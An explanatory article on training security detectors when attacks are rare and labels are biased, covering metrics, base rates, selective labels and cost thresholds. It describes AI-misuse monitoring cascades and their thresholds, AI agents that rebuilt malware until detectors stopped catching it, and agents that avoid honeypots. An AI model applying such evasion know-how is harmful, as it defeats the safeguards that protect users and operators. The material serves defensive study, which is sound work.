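# Training detectors of malicious activity when attacks are rare and attackers adapt

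## What a detector is and how it is normally trained

A detector of malicious activity is a program that scores each event, file, message or session and raises an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Businesses, governments and internet services use detectors because there is too much activity to inspect by hand. Engineers used to write most of the scoring rules and still write some, but now they usually use machine learning. They collect past cases, label which ones were attacks, and have an algorithm fit a scoring function to the examples. This is difficult in security because attacks are a tiny share of all activity, which leaves few attacks to learn from, and because attackers have a strong reason to change their methods once a detector starts catching them.

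A detector scores cases that are each either an attack or benign, and a good detector scores the attacks higher. Network intrusion detectors score the traffic between computers for signs of a break-in, malware detectors score files and running programs, and spam filters score email. Banks score card payments to find fraud. Companies that sell access to AI models run a newer kind of detector, which scores conversations for misuse, such as a request for help with malware or a biological weapon. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They range from a network of fake dating apps to espionage against government ministries.

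The right threshold for an alert depends on what the alert triggers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picks out messages about biology, chemistry or computer security, then a slower reasoning model checks them and blocks any response in a high-risk category. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may get deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The threshold has to be higher at the end of this process, where a false alert can lead to a customer losing their account, than at the first stage, where it wastes a little computing.

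Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a similar cascade at Anthropic. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second classifier. They set that classifier's threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. An operator can set a threshold this way without any examples of attacks, but won't know how many attacks score below it. To learn that, Cunningham and colleagues had to recruit people to attack the system.

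### Measuring a detector

Suppose an intrusion detector scores 10,000 sessions, of which 100 are attacks. It raises an alert on 90 of the attacks and on 99 benign sessions.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Benign | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that raise an alert, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that raise an alert, here 99 of 9,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are attacks, here 90 of 189, or 48%, so slightly more than half of the alerts an analyst reviews are false alarms.

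The detector's accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 98.91%. A program that never raises an alert would get all 9,900 benign sessions right and score higher, at 99%. Accuracy is close to useless when one class is so much larger than the other, because it mostly measures how the detector performs on the larger class.

Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so neither depends on the ratio of attacks to benign sessions. Precision is calculated from a column that includes both, so it depends on prevalence, the share of all sessions that are attacks. As attacks get rarer, precision falls even if the detector stays the same.

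Published precision and recall figures can depend on the test data. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reported a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7% for the first stage of an earlier version of its monitor. The positives in that test were conversations about biology, nearly all of which could be harmless. For the second stage, which has to separate dangerous biology from the rest, recall was 83.8% and precision 64.7%. OpenAI deliberately made that test hard by including many attacks that a previous version had missed, along with borderline cases. On ordinary traffic, precision would be different because the mix of cases is different, and recall probably would be too because the cases are easier. OpenAI said it accepted lower precision, and some blocking of safe uses, in order to catch more dangerous exchanges.

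All of these measures describe a detector at one threshold. To compare detectors before anyone has settled on a threshold, researchers mostly use two summary figures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign case. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, wrote both as averages over the scores $t$ that attacks receive:

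$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\big[\text{FPR}(t)\big]$$

$$\text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(t)}{A(t)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the prevalence, $\text{FPR}(t)$ is the false-positive rate with the threshold at $t$, and $A(t)$ is the share of all cases that score above $t$. AUROC is one minus the average, over all attacks, of the share of benign cases that outscore the attack. AUPRC is the average, over all attacks, of the precision the detector would have with its threshold at the attack's score.

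A small example shows how AUPRC can fall when attacks become rarer, even if AUROC stays the same. A detector scores five cases, which rank from highest to lowest as attack, benign, attack, benign, benign. One of the six possible pairs of an attack and a benign case is in the wrong order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Precision is 1 at the first attack and 2/3 at the second, and AUPRC is the average of the two, also 0.83. If each benign case is replaced with ten copies of itself, 10 of the 60 pairs are in the wrong order, so AUROC is still 0.83. But ten benign cases now rank above the second attack, so precision there drops to 2/12 and AUPRC falls to 0.58.

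McDermott and colleagues dispute the conclusion many researchers have drawn from this sort of behaviour, that AUPRC is the better measure whenever one class is rare. They found 424 publications that make the claim, 167 of them without a citation. In their proof, they consider a single mistake, a benign case ranked just above an attack, and work out how each measure changes when the two are swapped. AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the mistake was in the ranking, while AUPRC rises more if it was near the top. The choice should therefore depend on which mistakes do the most harm. They recommend AUROC where a miss is the more harmful error, as in early screening for cancer, and AUPRC where false positives are harmful and only the top of the ranking gets any follow-up.

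Attack detection fits both descriptions. A missed intrusion can be a disaster, which favors AUROC. But the advice about misses applies only if the operator can use a low threshold, and a detector that scans millions of benign messages usually needs a high one, which favors AUPRC. Neither metric can replace recall and the false-positive rate measured at the threshold the operator will use.

### Choosing the detector with the lowest average loss

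Training starts from a loss, a number that expresses how bad a given answer is in a given case. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In the standard theory, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, set out for non-specialists, the risk of a classifier is its average loss over a probability distribution $P$ of cases and their true classes. With $x$ for a case, $y$ for its class, $f$ for the detector and $\ell$ for the loss:

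$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Expected-risk minimisation means choosing the detector with the smallest $R(f)$. Nobody knows $P$, so nobody can compute $R(f)$. What engineers can compute is the average loss over the $n$ labelled cases they have collected, the empirical risk, and they minimise that instead:

$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

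This second procedure is called empirical risk minimisation. Practitioners hope that a detector with a low average loss on the sample also has a low average loss on $P$.

The result depends heavily on the loss. The detector in the table makes 109 mistakes in 10,000 sessions, for an empirical risk of 0.0109. A program that never raises an alert makes 100, for a risk of 0.0100, so it has the lower risk if every mistake counts the same. The remedy is to give missed attacks more weight. If a miss counts $c$ times as much as a false alert, the detector's total loss is $10c + 99$ and the other program's is $100c$, so the detector has the lower loss when $c$ exceeds 1.1. More generally, the best possible rule raises an alert whenever the probability of an attack is at least $1/(1+c)$. This threshold is 50% when the two errors count the same and 1% when a miss counts 99 times as much.

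A detector with low empirical risk can also be useless. For example, a malware detector that only lists the exact fingerprints of every malicious file in its training set makes no mistakes on that set, but it misses any new file that differs by even a single byte. This is one reason *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defines empirical risk minimisation as a search within a class of candidate functions chosen in advance. If the class is narrow enough, a function that fits the sample must have captured some regularity that other cases share. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say that a classifier generalises well when its empirical risk is close to its true risk.

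All of this rests on the assumption that every case, past or future, is an independent draw from one fixed distribution $P$. *Large-Scale Sequential Learning for Recommender and Engineering Systems* (2022) says informally that the training examples and the future observations come from the same source. The theory applies widely because $P$ can have any shape, but the training cases must be a fair sample. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that they are not in drug discovery, because chemists hand-pick the compounds they test. Records of attacks have a similar problem. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts, and the researchers then kept those with enough detail to classify. That is a reasonable way to study attackers, but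 it leaves out those who were not caught or whose accounts had too little detail.

The formula also assumes that $P$ does not depend on $f$, so future cases are the same whichever detector the engineer picks. This is reasonable for handwritten digits, because people don't change how they write a 7 when the post office buys a new scanner. It can fail for malware. Anthropic describes a group, which it links to Russian espionage, whose AI agents monitored whether security products were detecting its malware. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected, then staged it for live operations. The files this group sends out therefore depend on the detectors in use. Anthropic selected its cases for being notable, so this one shows that such attackers exist but not how common they are.

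Scarcity of attacks and adaptation by attackers therefore damage different parts of the procedure. Scarcity makes the sample a poor guide to $P$, because a handful of known attacks may look little like the rest. More examples from the same source would help, since $P$ itself has not changed. Adaptation changes $P$ in response to $f$, so the detector with the lowest average loss on past cases can do badly once attackers have reacted to it, and adding more old attacks does not fix that. Attacks also change for reasons unrelated to the detector, such as when victims move to new software. Change over time, whatever its cause, is usually called drift.

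### Learning from attacks or only from normal behaviour

The procedure above is supervised learning, in which each training case is labeled as an attack or benign. For spam, people read emails and label them by hand, which von Luxburg and Schölkopf use as their example of labels that are sometimes wrong. At an AI service, the labels can come from enforcement. Anthropic says that its investigators routinely review suspicious activity, and that it bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve its classifiers.

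Anomaly detection does not need labelled attacks for training. Engineers fit a model to ordinary activity and score each new case by how improbable it is under that model. A login at an unusual hour from an unfamiliar country gets a high score even if no recorded attack looked like that. Writers on intrusion detection use the term loosely. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* (2021), a study of intrusion data sets, applies it both to methods that look for clusters and outliers and to classifiers that need records labelled normal and anomalous. Only the cluster and outlier methods can work without attack labels. In the narrow sense, "anomaly detection" means detectors that model only normal behaviour.

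An older alternative to both is to match activity against signatures, which are patterns copied from known attacks. (Intrusion researchers often call this "misuse detection", which has nothing to do with the misuse of AI services.) *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the usual trade-off. Signature systems are very precise on the attacks they were written for but fail on new variants, while anomaly detectors can catch entirely new attacks but raise more false alarms. A supervised detector falls between the two. It can recognise new attacks that share features with the ones it was trained on, so which new attacks it catches depends on what was in the training set.

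Anomaly detectors raise false alarms because unusual activity is often innocent. *Benchmarking the Benchmark* lists network failures as anomalies alongside intrusions, and a software update or a new employee can look just as unusual. The method also relies on attacks being unusual, and an attacker who knows what the detector treats as normal can try to stay within it. An operator can train an anomaly detector without any examples of attacks, but still needs a set of known attacks to measure its recall.

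## Where attack examples come from and why they are few

Security researchers often have too few examples of attacks. *Taming Data Challenges in ML-based Security Tasks Using Generative AI* (Kanchi, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 papers from leading venues, each of which had built at least one security classifier. Twenty of the papers reported that limited or biased training data had hurt the classifier. Ten reported class imbalance, nine a lack of examples of particular attack patterns, and eight too few samples overall (some reported more than one problem). The true numbers are probably higher, because other papers may have had these problems without reporting them.

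### Sources of attack data

The most direct source of attack examples is an organisation's own record of past incidents. In online retail, a common label for fraud is the chargeback, which *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) describes as a return of money to the cardholder initiated by the card's issuing bank. Incident records are especially useful because both the attacks and the benign activity are real and come from the system the detector will protect. But they include only attacks that somebody noticed, and they reflect one organisation's customers. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, is an extreme case because its real payments came from only six agents, one of which made 81.6% of the payments. A detector trained on those records would mostly learn what is normal for a single customer.

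Malware researchers can also use feeds, which are streams of malicious files that security companies and their users have caught and shared. A feed can supply many more examples than any one victim sees, but only of malware that somebody recognised. It contains no benign files, so researchers have to get those elsewhere, and a detector may then learn to tell the two sources apart instead of learning what makes a file malicious. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) found something similar in a public collection of memory snapshots from infected and supposedly clean machines. The benign snapshots came from busier machines, and a single feature of the machine was enough to separate the classes.

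A honeypot is a vulnerable-looking decoy system that its operator puts online to record what attackers do. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so almost everything it records is hostile, but most of this activity is automated and indiscriminate. Reworr (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, ran decoy servers with hidden text meant to make an AI agent reveal itself. In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempted attacks, of which 8 looked like the work of AI agents. This 2024 count does not show how common such agents are now. What a decoy attracts can also depend on its location, so the network in *Characterizing Large-Scale Adversarial Activities Through Large-Scale Honey-Nets* (2025) was spread across several regions.

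Careful attackers may not show up in honeypot data. *An Attack-Driven Incident Response and Defense System (ADIRDS)* (2025) lists signs that give a honeypot away, such as too many open services, fake database contents, and account names that don't follow the company's usual pattern. AI agents can look for such signs too. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), researchers have already let attack agents skip machines they suspect of being honeypots.

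Researchers who want a labelled record of a whole attack can stage one. *End-To-End Anomaly Detection for Identifying Malicious Cyber Behavior through NLP-Based Log Embeddings* (2021) describes OpTC, a data set from the US defence research agency DARPA that has more than 17 billion events from about 500 computers, along with notes on what a team playing the attackers did. The times in the notes often differ from those in the logs by a few seconds, so the matches had to be checked by hand for *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026). The benign activity is a bigger problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Data?* that automated generators produced most of it in OpTC and a related DARPA collection, which makes it monotonous. A detector that learns this activity as normal may raise alerts on the more varied behaviour of real people.

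Staging attacks is also slow. The data set in *Multi-Source Cybersecurity Logs* (2026) took 13 months to collect and contains 870 sessions of 20 minutes each. Only 70 of them are attacks, or about 23 hours of attack activity. That 8% share reflects the researchers' schedule, not how often attacks happen in practice. Adding artificial attacks to real activity takes less work. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) used real network logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory with simulated attack traffic mixed in, so here too the attack and normal examples come from different sources.

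An attack written for a data set might not work. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) includes 231 "skills", packages of instructions and files for AI agents, that a model generated to be malicious. They are labeled malicious because of that intent. Nobody had run all of them to check that they work, so the study does not use them to count a scanner's hits and misses.

In a full simulation, a program generates both the ordinary activity and the attacks, so every label is known. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery platform in New York with 81 million orders and inserts kinds of fraud that real platforms have suffered. However, the program may leave a mark on its attacks that real ones would not have. An ordinary refund for a missing item in *Argo-Bench* charges the restaurant 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the price. For one fraud scheme and its innocent lookalikes,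 the simulator added random noise to the restaurant's share, so 664 of the year's 424,807 refunds matched none of these percentages. All 664 were at the 98 storefronts that the simulator had injected, and a single pass over the refunds would find every suspect. Tomitsuka and colleagues discovered this while reading records of how AI agents had attempted the task.

### Why a balanced set is hard to assemble

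The first obstacle is arithmetic. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, considers a company that sells access to an AI model and wants 1,000 examples of malicious transactions. If one transaction in 10,000 is malicious, the company has to scan

$$N = \frac{1{,}000}{1/10{,}000} = 10{,}000{,}000$$

transactions to find them. Lee chose a deliberately low rate, from a plausible range of 0.01% to 5%. At the top of the range, 20,000 transactions would be enough. The range itself is an informed guess, which Lee reached by starting from figures for bot traffic on the open internet and allowing for the payment and identity checks that keep most of it out.

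Judging transactions also takes more work than scanning them. If a person needed a minute to judge each one, ten million would take about 83 years of full-time work. The 1,000 attacks would also be unevenly spread across types, so a type that accounts for 3% of attacks would contribute only about 30 examples. Discarding most of the benign transactions would balance the data, but the company would still have to find the attacks first.

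A large enough dataset can contain many attacks even when attacks are rare. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, used more than 75 million online card payments from 2013 to 2015, of which only about 0.2%, or around 150,000, were fraudulent. Few organisations see this much traffic, and the rest could match it only by pooling their records, which they are reluctant to do. Lee argues that an AI provider that published its confirmed attacks would reveal how many had got through, expose itself to legal trouble, and show attackers what its detectors look for. Companies that are broken into have much the same reasons to keep quiet. Tomitsuka and colleagues add that the systems holding a company's transactions also hold its payroll and customer records, and that anonymising such data can break the links between tables. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues released part of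 their data in anonymised form, but had to invent examples of the fraud rules because the real ones were confidential.

Successful attacks may go undiscovered for years. In the data behind *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph* (2025), only 30% of corporate frauds were discovered in the year they happened, and 2.2% were still undetected after eight years. For testing, the paper therefore trusts a "no fraud" label only if it is at least eight years old. These figures exclude frauds that nobody has discovered yet.

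Card fraud is discovered faster. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) found that, on a real system, the bank had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. Most of the rest took up to ten days. The delay is partly because cardholders have to notice the fraud. In a survey of victims, *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024) found that 75 had spotted it on a statement and 53 through a notification. If an engineer trained a detector on yesterday's payments and counted everything unreported as benign, about 70% of the newly defrauded cards would have the wrong label. Waiting a month would fix most of the labels, but the detector would then be learning from month-old attacks.

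### When only alerts get investigated

Some attacks are never labelled as attacks, because organisations mostly investigate cases that have already raised an alert. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded label as $Y = ZY^*$. In attack detection, $Y^*$ would be 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign case, and $Z$ would be 1 if somebody investigated. The recorded label $Y$ is then 0 for every benign case and every attack that nobody investigated.

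The detector in the earlier table raised alerts on 90 of 100 attacks. If analysts check only the alerts, the other 10 attacks enter the next training set labeled as benign. The detector's recall, measured from these records, will also be 100%, because the only attacks recorded are the ones it caught. Measured recall would stay at 100% even if attackers changed their methods and the detector began to miss half of the attacks.

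How much the wrong labels damage training depends on which attacks have them. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assumes that every fraud has the same chance $\eta$ of going unrecorded. In that case

$$P(Y=1 \mid x) = (1-\eta)\,P(Y^*=1 \mid x)$$

and every case's probability of carrying an attack label shrinks by the same factor. The order of the cases does not change, so with enough data a detector can still learn to rank them correctly. Alert-driven labels break this assumption. The attacks that escape are the ones the old detector found least suspicious, and the new detector learns from them that such cases are benign.

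On the simulated delivery platform, for example, the automated risk engine warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and deactivated 203, of whom 199 were stealing orders. But 254 of the 456 it left active were also thieves. Tomitsuka and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to find the thieves among couriers whom the engine had warned later in the year and never deactivated. Astra trained several classifiers on the first-half decisions, plus any thefts that staff had confirmed, and reached an AUROC of 0.932 on held-out labels of the same kind. It then took action against a single courier, who was not one of the 78 target thieves. The test labels had the same kind of errors as the training labels, so a useless detector scored well. This was one run, with a prompt that recommended the engine's history as a guide. Given a shorter prompt without that advice, Astra checked physical evidence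 about deliveries instead and caught 40 of the 78.

Card fraud is a milder case, because cardholders report some of the frauds that investigators miss. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe how investigators phone the holders of a few suspicious cards each day and label those cards' recent transactions. Other transactions stay unlabelled until a cardholder disputes them or enough time passes for the system to count them as genuine. The detector therefore has a small set of recent labels from investigators and a much larger set of older labels. In their main experiment, investigators could check 100 cards a day and the other labels arrived after a week.

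They trained one model on each set and averaged the two scores. On the 2014–2015 data, 77% of the averaged detector's alerts were frauds, compared with 61% for a model trained on both sets pooled together. The figure was 73% for the model trained only on investigated cases, and 63% for an idealised model that had immediate labels for every recent transaction. But the model trained only on investigated cases had the lowest AUROC of all, at 0.87 against 0.96 for the idealised model. Investigated cases resemble the most suspicious payments, so they are good training for ranking those payments but poor training for ranking the rest. If the test data also counts unnoticed frauds as genuine payments, none of these figures account for them.

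The precision of the alerts fell from 73% to 68% with importance weighting, the standard correction for a biased sample. This method gives less weight to the kinds of cases that were more likely to be selected, which here were the riskiest payments. The weighted model was also a different variety of random forest, which may explain part of the drop. The correction did work when Dal Pozzolo and colleagues selected training cases at random from payments above €500, so selection no longer depended on how suspicious a payment looked.

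Another remedy is to deliberately investigate some less suspicious cases. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, study an insurer that updates its model after each investigation. If the insurer always investigates the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, it keeps learning about the same kind of claim and may never discover that its model is wrong about the others. They propose choosing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud. In their simulations, this method recovered the true pattern of fraud, while always choosing the top claim could fail to do so. They conjecture general conditions for success but do not prove them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues had considered asking investigators to check informative cases but rejected the idea as unrealistic, because each check on a probably genuine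 payment would replace a check on a risky one. The simulations don't show how much fraud a real insurer would miss while improving its model this way.

### A simulated AI service with three sets of labels

The courier labels made a bad detector look good, but flawed labels in Lee's study had the opposite effect. No company running a real AI service knows which of its sessions are attacks, so Lee simulated a fictional company called Five Elements Inc. The simulator first draws a campaign's purpose, who is behind it, and how sophisticated they are. The most common purpose, at 30% of campaigns, is distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by harvesting its answers. A distillation campaign averages about 12 accounts, which behave like ordinary users until the harvesting begins. The simulator then runs the campaign day by day. The platform limits or suspends some accounts, and sophisticated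 attackers respond by moving work to the remaining ones.

Each session has three labels. The "oracle" label is the truth, which is available only in the simulator. The "golden" label marks attacks that investigators eventually confirm, typically 14 to 90 days later. For distillation, only 10% of sessions ever get this label. The "operational" label comes from the platform's own suspensions and is the kind that real safety teams mostly have. It also arrives late, and it contains errors, such as innocent accounts marked as malicious and missed attackers. Lee applied each error to a whole account, because an analyst who decides that an account is malicious will usually relabel its history too.

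Lee trained a detector built from decision trees on the operational labels, then tested it on later sessions from accounts that were not in the training data. All the results below are for this detector on these test sessions.

| Test labels | Share labelled as attacks | AUROC | AUPRC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | 1.47% | 0.842 | 0.313 | 37.9% |
| Golden | 0.70% | 0.994 | 0.609 | 80.1% |
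| Oracle | 3.22% | 0.997 | 0.993 | 99.3% |

Lee concludes that the detector is more accurate than the labels used to evaluate it. The AUPRC figures must be interpreted carefully because AUPRC depends on prevalence, and each set of labels implies a different prevalence. The golden labels mark only about a fifth of the true attacks. A detector that ranked every true attack above every benign session, but ordered the attacks randomly, would have an AUPRC of only 0.22 on the golden labels, because most of the attacks at the top would be counted as false alarms.

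Most of the drop in AUROC to 0.842 on operational labels must come from innocent accounts that were labeled malicious and that the detector correctly scores low. Missed attacks are at most about 3% of sessions, so they could lower AUROC by only about 0.03. If the mislabeled accounts score like typical benign ones, they would have to make up roughly 30% of the operational attack labels.

Lee also used the detector to identify the type of attack. Choosing the most probable answer usually gave "benign", because about 98% of sessions are benign. With this rule, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0 for distillation, even though the detector ranked distillation sessions well. Setting a separate threshold for each type, and accepting "benign" only when it was nearly certain, raised the average F1 across all types from 0.295 to 0.489. No rule raised F1 above 0.05 for agentic misuse,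 where an attacker uses the service's own tools to attack.

The experiment is good evidence that operational labels can make a detector look much worse than it is, since only the labels changed between the tests. It can't show how large the gap would be at a real company, because Lee set the delays and error rates by hand. The 0.993 score is weak evidence that the detector would catch real attackers, because Lee wrote the rules for how attackers behave and the detector learned some of those rules. Lee excluded features that nearly revealed the answer, but doesn't settle how circular the result is and calls the oracle scores an optimistic ceiling.

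The simulated label errors are probably also less harmful to training than real ones. They depend largely on the type of attack, not on how well a particular account imitates an ordinary user. Within each type, they are therefore close to the random errors that leave a ranking intact, and the detector can learn from the labelled attacks what the unlabelled ones look like. At a real service, the accounts that escape labelling are more likely to be the convincing ones. The simulated attackers also respond only to the platform's limits and suspensions. They could not adapt to the detector because Lee trained it on the finished log.

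## What rarity does to alerts, training and testing

Perfect labels would not make attacks any more common, and rarity alone can make most of a detector's alerts false. Bayes' rule gives precision from three numbers: the prevalence $\pi$, the recall $r$ and the false-positive rate $f$. Attacks that raise an alert make up $\pi r$ of all cases, and benign cases that raise one make up $(1-\pi)f$, so

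$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

The rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{r}{f}$$

The intrusion detector in the earlier table has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, so an alert multiplies the odds of an attack by 90. Its precision is 48% when 1 session in 100 is an attack, 8% when 1 in 1,000 is, and below 1% when 1 in 10,000 is.

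### Axelsson's million records

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this rule to an imaginary site with a few dozen computers that produce a million audit records (log entries) a day. Attackers break in twice a day, and each intrusion leaves traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 20 in a million, or 0.00002. The table shows the results for a detector with perfect recall and for one with 70% recall, which Axelsson thought more realistic.

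| False-positive rate | False alerts a day | Precision at 100% recall | Precision at 70% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 16.7% | 12.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Even a detector that never misses an attack needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alerts are real. Raising recall helps much less than lowering the false-positive rate, because recall can't go above 100%. Going from 70% to 100% recall improves the odds that an alert is real by a factor of 1.4, while false-positive rates can differ by a factor of a thousand. A high share of benign records among those that raise no alert is almost no evidence that a detector is good, because at this site that share would be 99.998% even if the detector caught nothing.

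The precision a detector needs depends on the people who read its alerts. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and borrowed from research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. Those studies suggested that most people would stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings were false. Several of the intrusion detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high for the imaginary site, though the best came close to the rate it needed. Axelsson suspected that one of the main tests made the detectors look better than they were, because its benign traffic didn't change between training and testing.

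The figure of two intrusions a day is an assumption, and Axelsson calls the probabilities subjective. With 20 intrusions a day, a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the same precision. But the number of benign records grows as computers get faster, and Axelsson saw no reason why intrusions would increase as fast.

The odds form also shows why AI companies check traffic in two stages. With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a first detector at Axelsson's site would flag about 1,020 records a day, 20 of them attacks. About 2% of the flagged records would be attacks, a thousand times the prevalence in the original traffic. If a second detector catches 90% of those attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign records, it will raise 28 alerts, 18 of them real. However, the engineer has to measure that 1% on benign records that the first detector flagged, which are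 probably harder to classify than ordinary traffic.

### Records, sessions and accounts

All of these figures depend on what counts as one case. Axelsson also divided the day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each, with each intrusion falling within a single event. Prevalence is still 0.00002, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 still gives a precision of 66.7%, but it produces one false alert a day instead of ten.

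Mixing units, such as records and intrusions, can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a detector scores single records and, on one day, flags all 20 attack records, ten from each of two intrusions, plus 10 unrelated benign ones. Precision by record is 20 out of 30, or 67%. An analyst who groups the attack records by intrusion will see two real incidents and ten false leads, so precision is 2 out of 12, or 17%. Recall, by contrast, rises when counted by intrusion. A detector that catches 70% of attack records would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten in each intrusion if its misses were independent, but they often won't be, since whatever hides one record of an intrusion may hide the rest.

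For an AI service or a bank, the natural unit is often the account, because that is what staff suspend. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats the base rate as the share of hackers among users, and notes that even with a good detector, a user who triggers an alert may be more likely innocent than not. It therefore studies waiting for further evidence before acting. In its simulations, a rule that recalculates how long to wait did better than acting after a fixed number of alerts.

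Waiting for several alerts before suspending an account can make suspensions much more accurate. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 is malicious, each account has 30 sessions, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of benign sessions. If staff suspend accounts after one alert, they will suspend 26% of innocent accounts, and fewer than 1 suspension in 200 will be correct. If they wait for five alerts, only about 1 innocent account in 86,000 will reach five by chance. A malicious account with ten attack sessions, each with a 90% chance of an alert, will nearly always reach five, so about 99% of suspensions will be correct. This assumes that false alerts occur at random among innocent accounts. In practice, a security researcher who triggers one alert will probably trigger many, and a patient attacker can spread the work over enough accounts to keep each below five alerts.

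### Correcting for a low prevalence

Low prevalence can make a trained detector look useless when only its threshold is wrong, as happened with distillation in Lee's simulated service. The fix is to set the threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a case is an attack, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alert and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a miss. Raising an alert costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$ on average, and staying silent costs $p\,c_{FN}$. An alert is therefore worthwhile when

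$$p \ge \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

which is the earlier $1/(1+c)$ rule with the two costs written separately. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, extends it to cases where correct decisions have costs or benefits too. In one illustration, a bank earns 2% on a genuine card payment and loses the full amount of a fraudulent one. Refusing a genuine payment costs it $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraud is worth $20 because it may prevent more. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, but a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%. Most of the $1,000 payments it refuses near that threshold will be genuine.

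The rule needs probabilities that are correct for the traffic the detector will see. Engineers often balance their training data, for example by discarding most of the benign cases, and a model trained on such data produces scores that are far too high for ordinary traffic. If a share $b$ of the training cases were attacks and the real prevalence is $\pi$, the corrected probability $p'$ satisfies

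$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{b/(1-b)}$$

A score of 0.9 from a balanced model means odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the correction divides those odds by 999, which leaves a probability of about 0.9%. An engineer who forgot the correction and applied a 1% threshold to the raw scores would raise alerts on cases with about 1 chance in 99,000 of being attacks.

*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) gives this correction for logistic regression, a model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. In that model, the correction changes only the constant term. Elkan proved that the same relation holds between true probabilities, whatever the model. The correction never changes the order of the cases, so it has no effect on AUROC, and moving the threshold instead can flag the same cases.

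The correction assumes that attacks and benign cases in the training data look like those in use. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found that it works for models trained after discarding benign cases but not for those trained with invented attacks, which change what attacks look like in the training data. Another option is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to convert raw scores into probabilities. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that it may be appropriate after discarding benign cases only if it would have worked on a model trained on all the data.

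Elkan advises training on the data as they come and then choosing the threshold. In theory, rebalancing has little effect on the choice of questions in a decision tree, a model built from a sequence of yes-or-no questions. It does matter for pruning, which removes branches that seem to add little. When attacks are rare, pruning can reduce the tree to a single answer, "benign", and changing the threshold cannot then recover the lost ranking.

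### Too few attacks to learn from

A shortage of attack examples is a separate problem that no alert threshold can fix. A model trained on only 20 attacks may rely on the wrong features and therefore rank some harmless activity above attacks.

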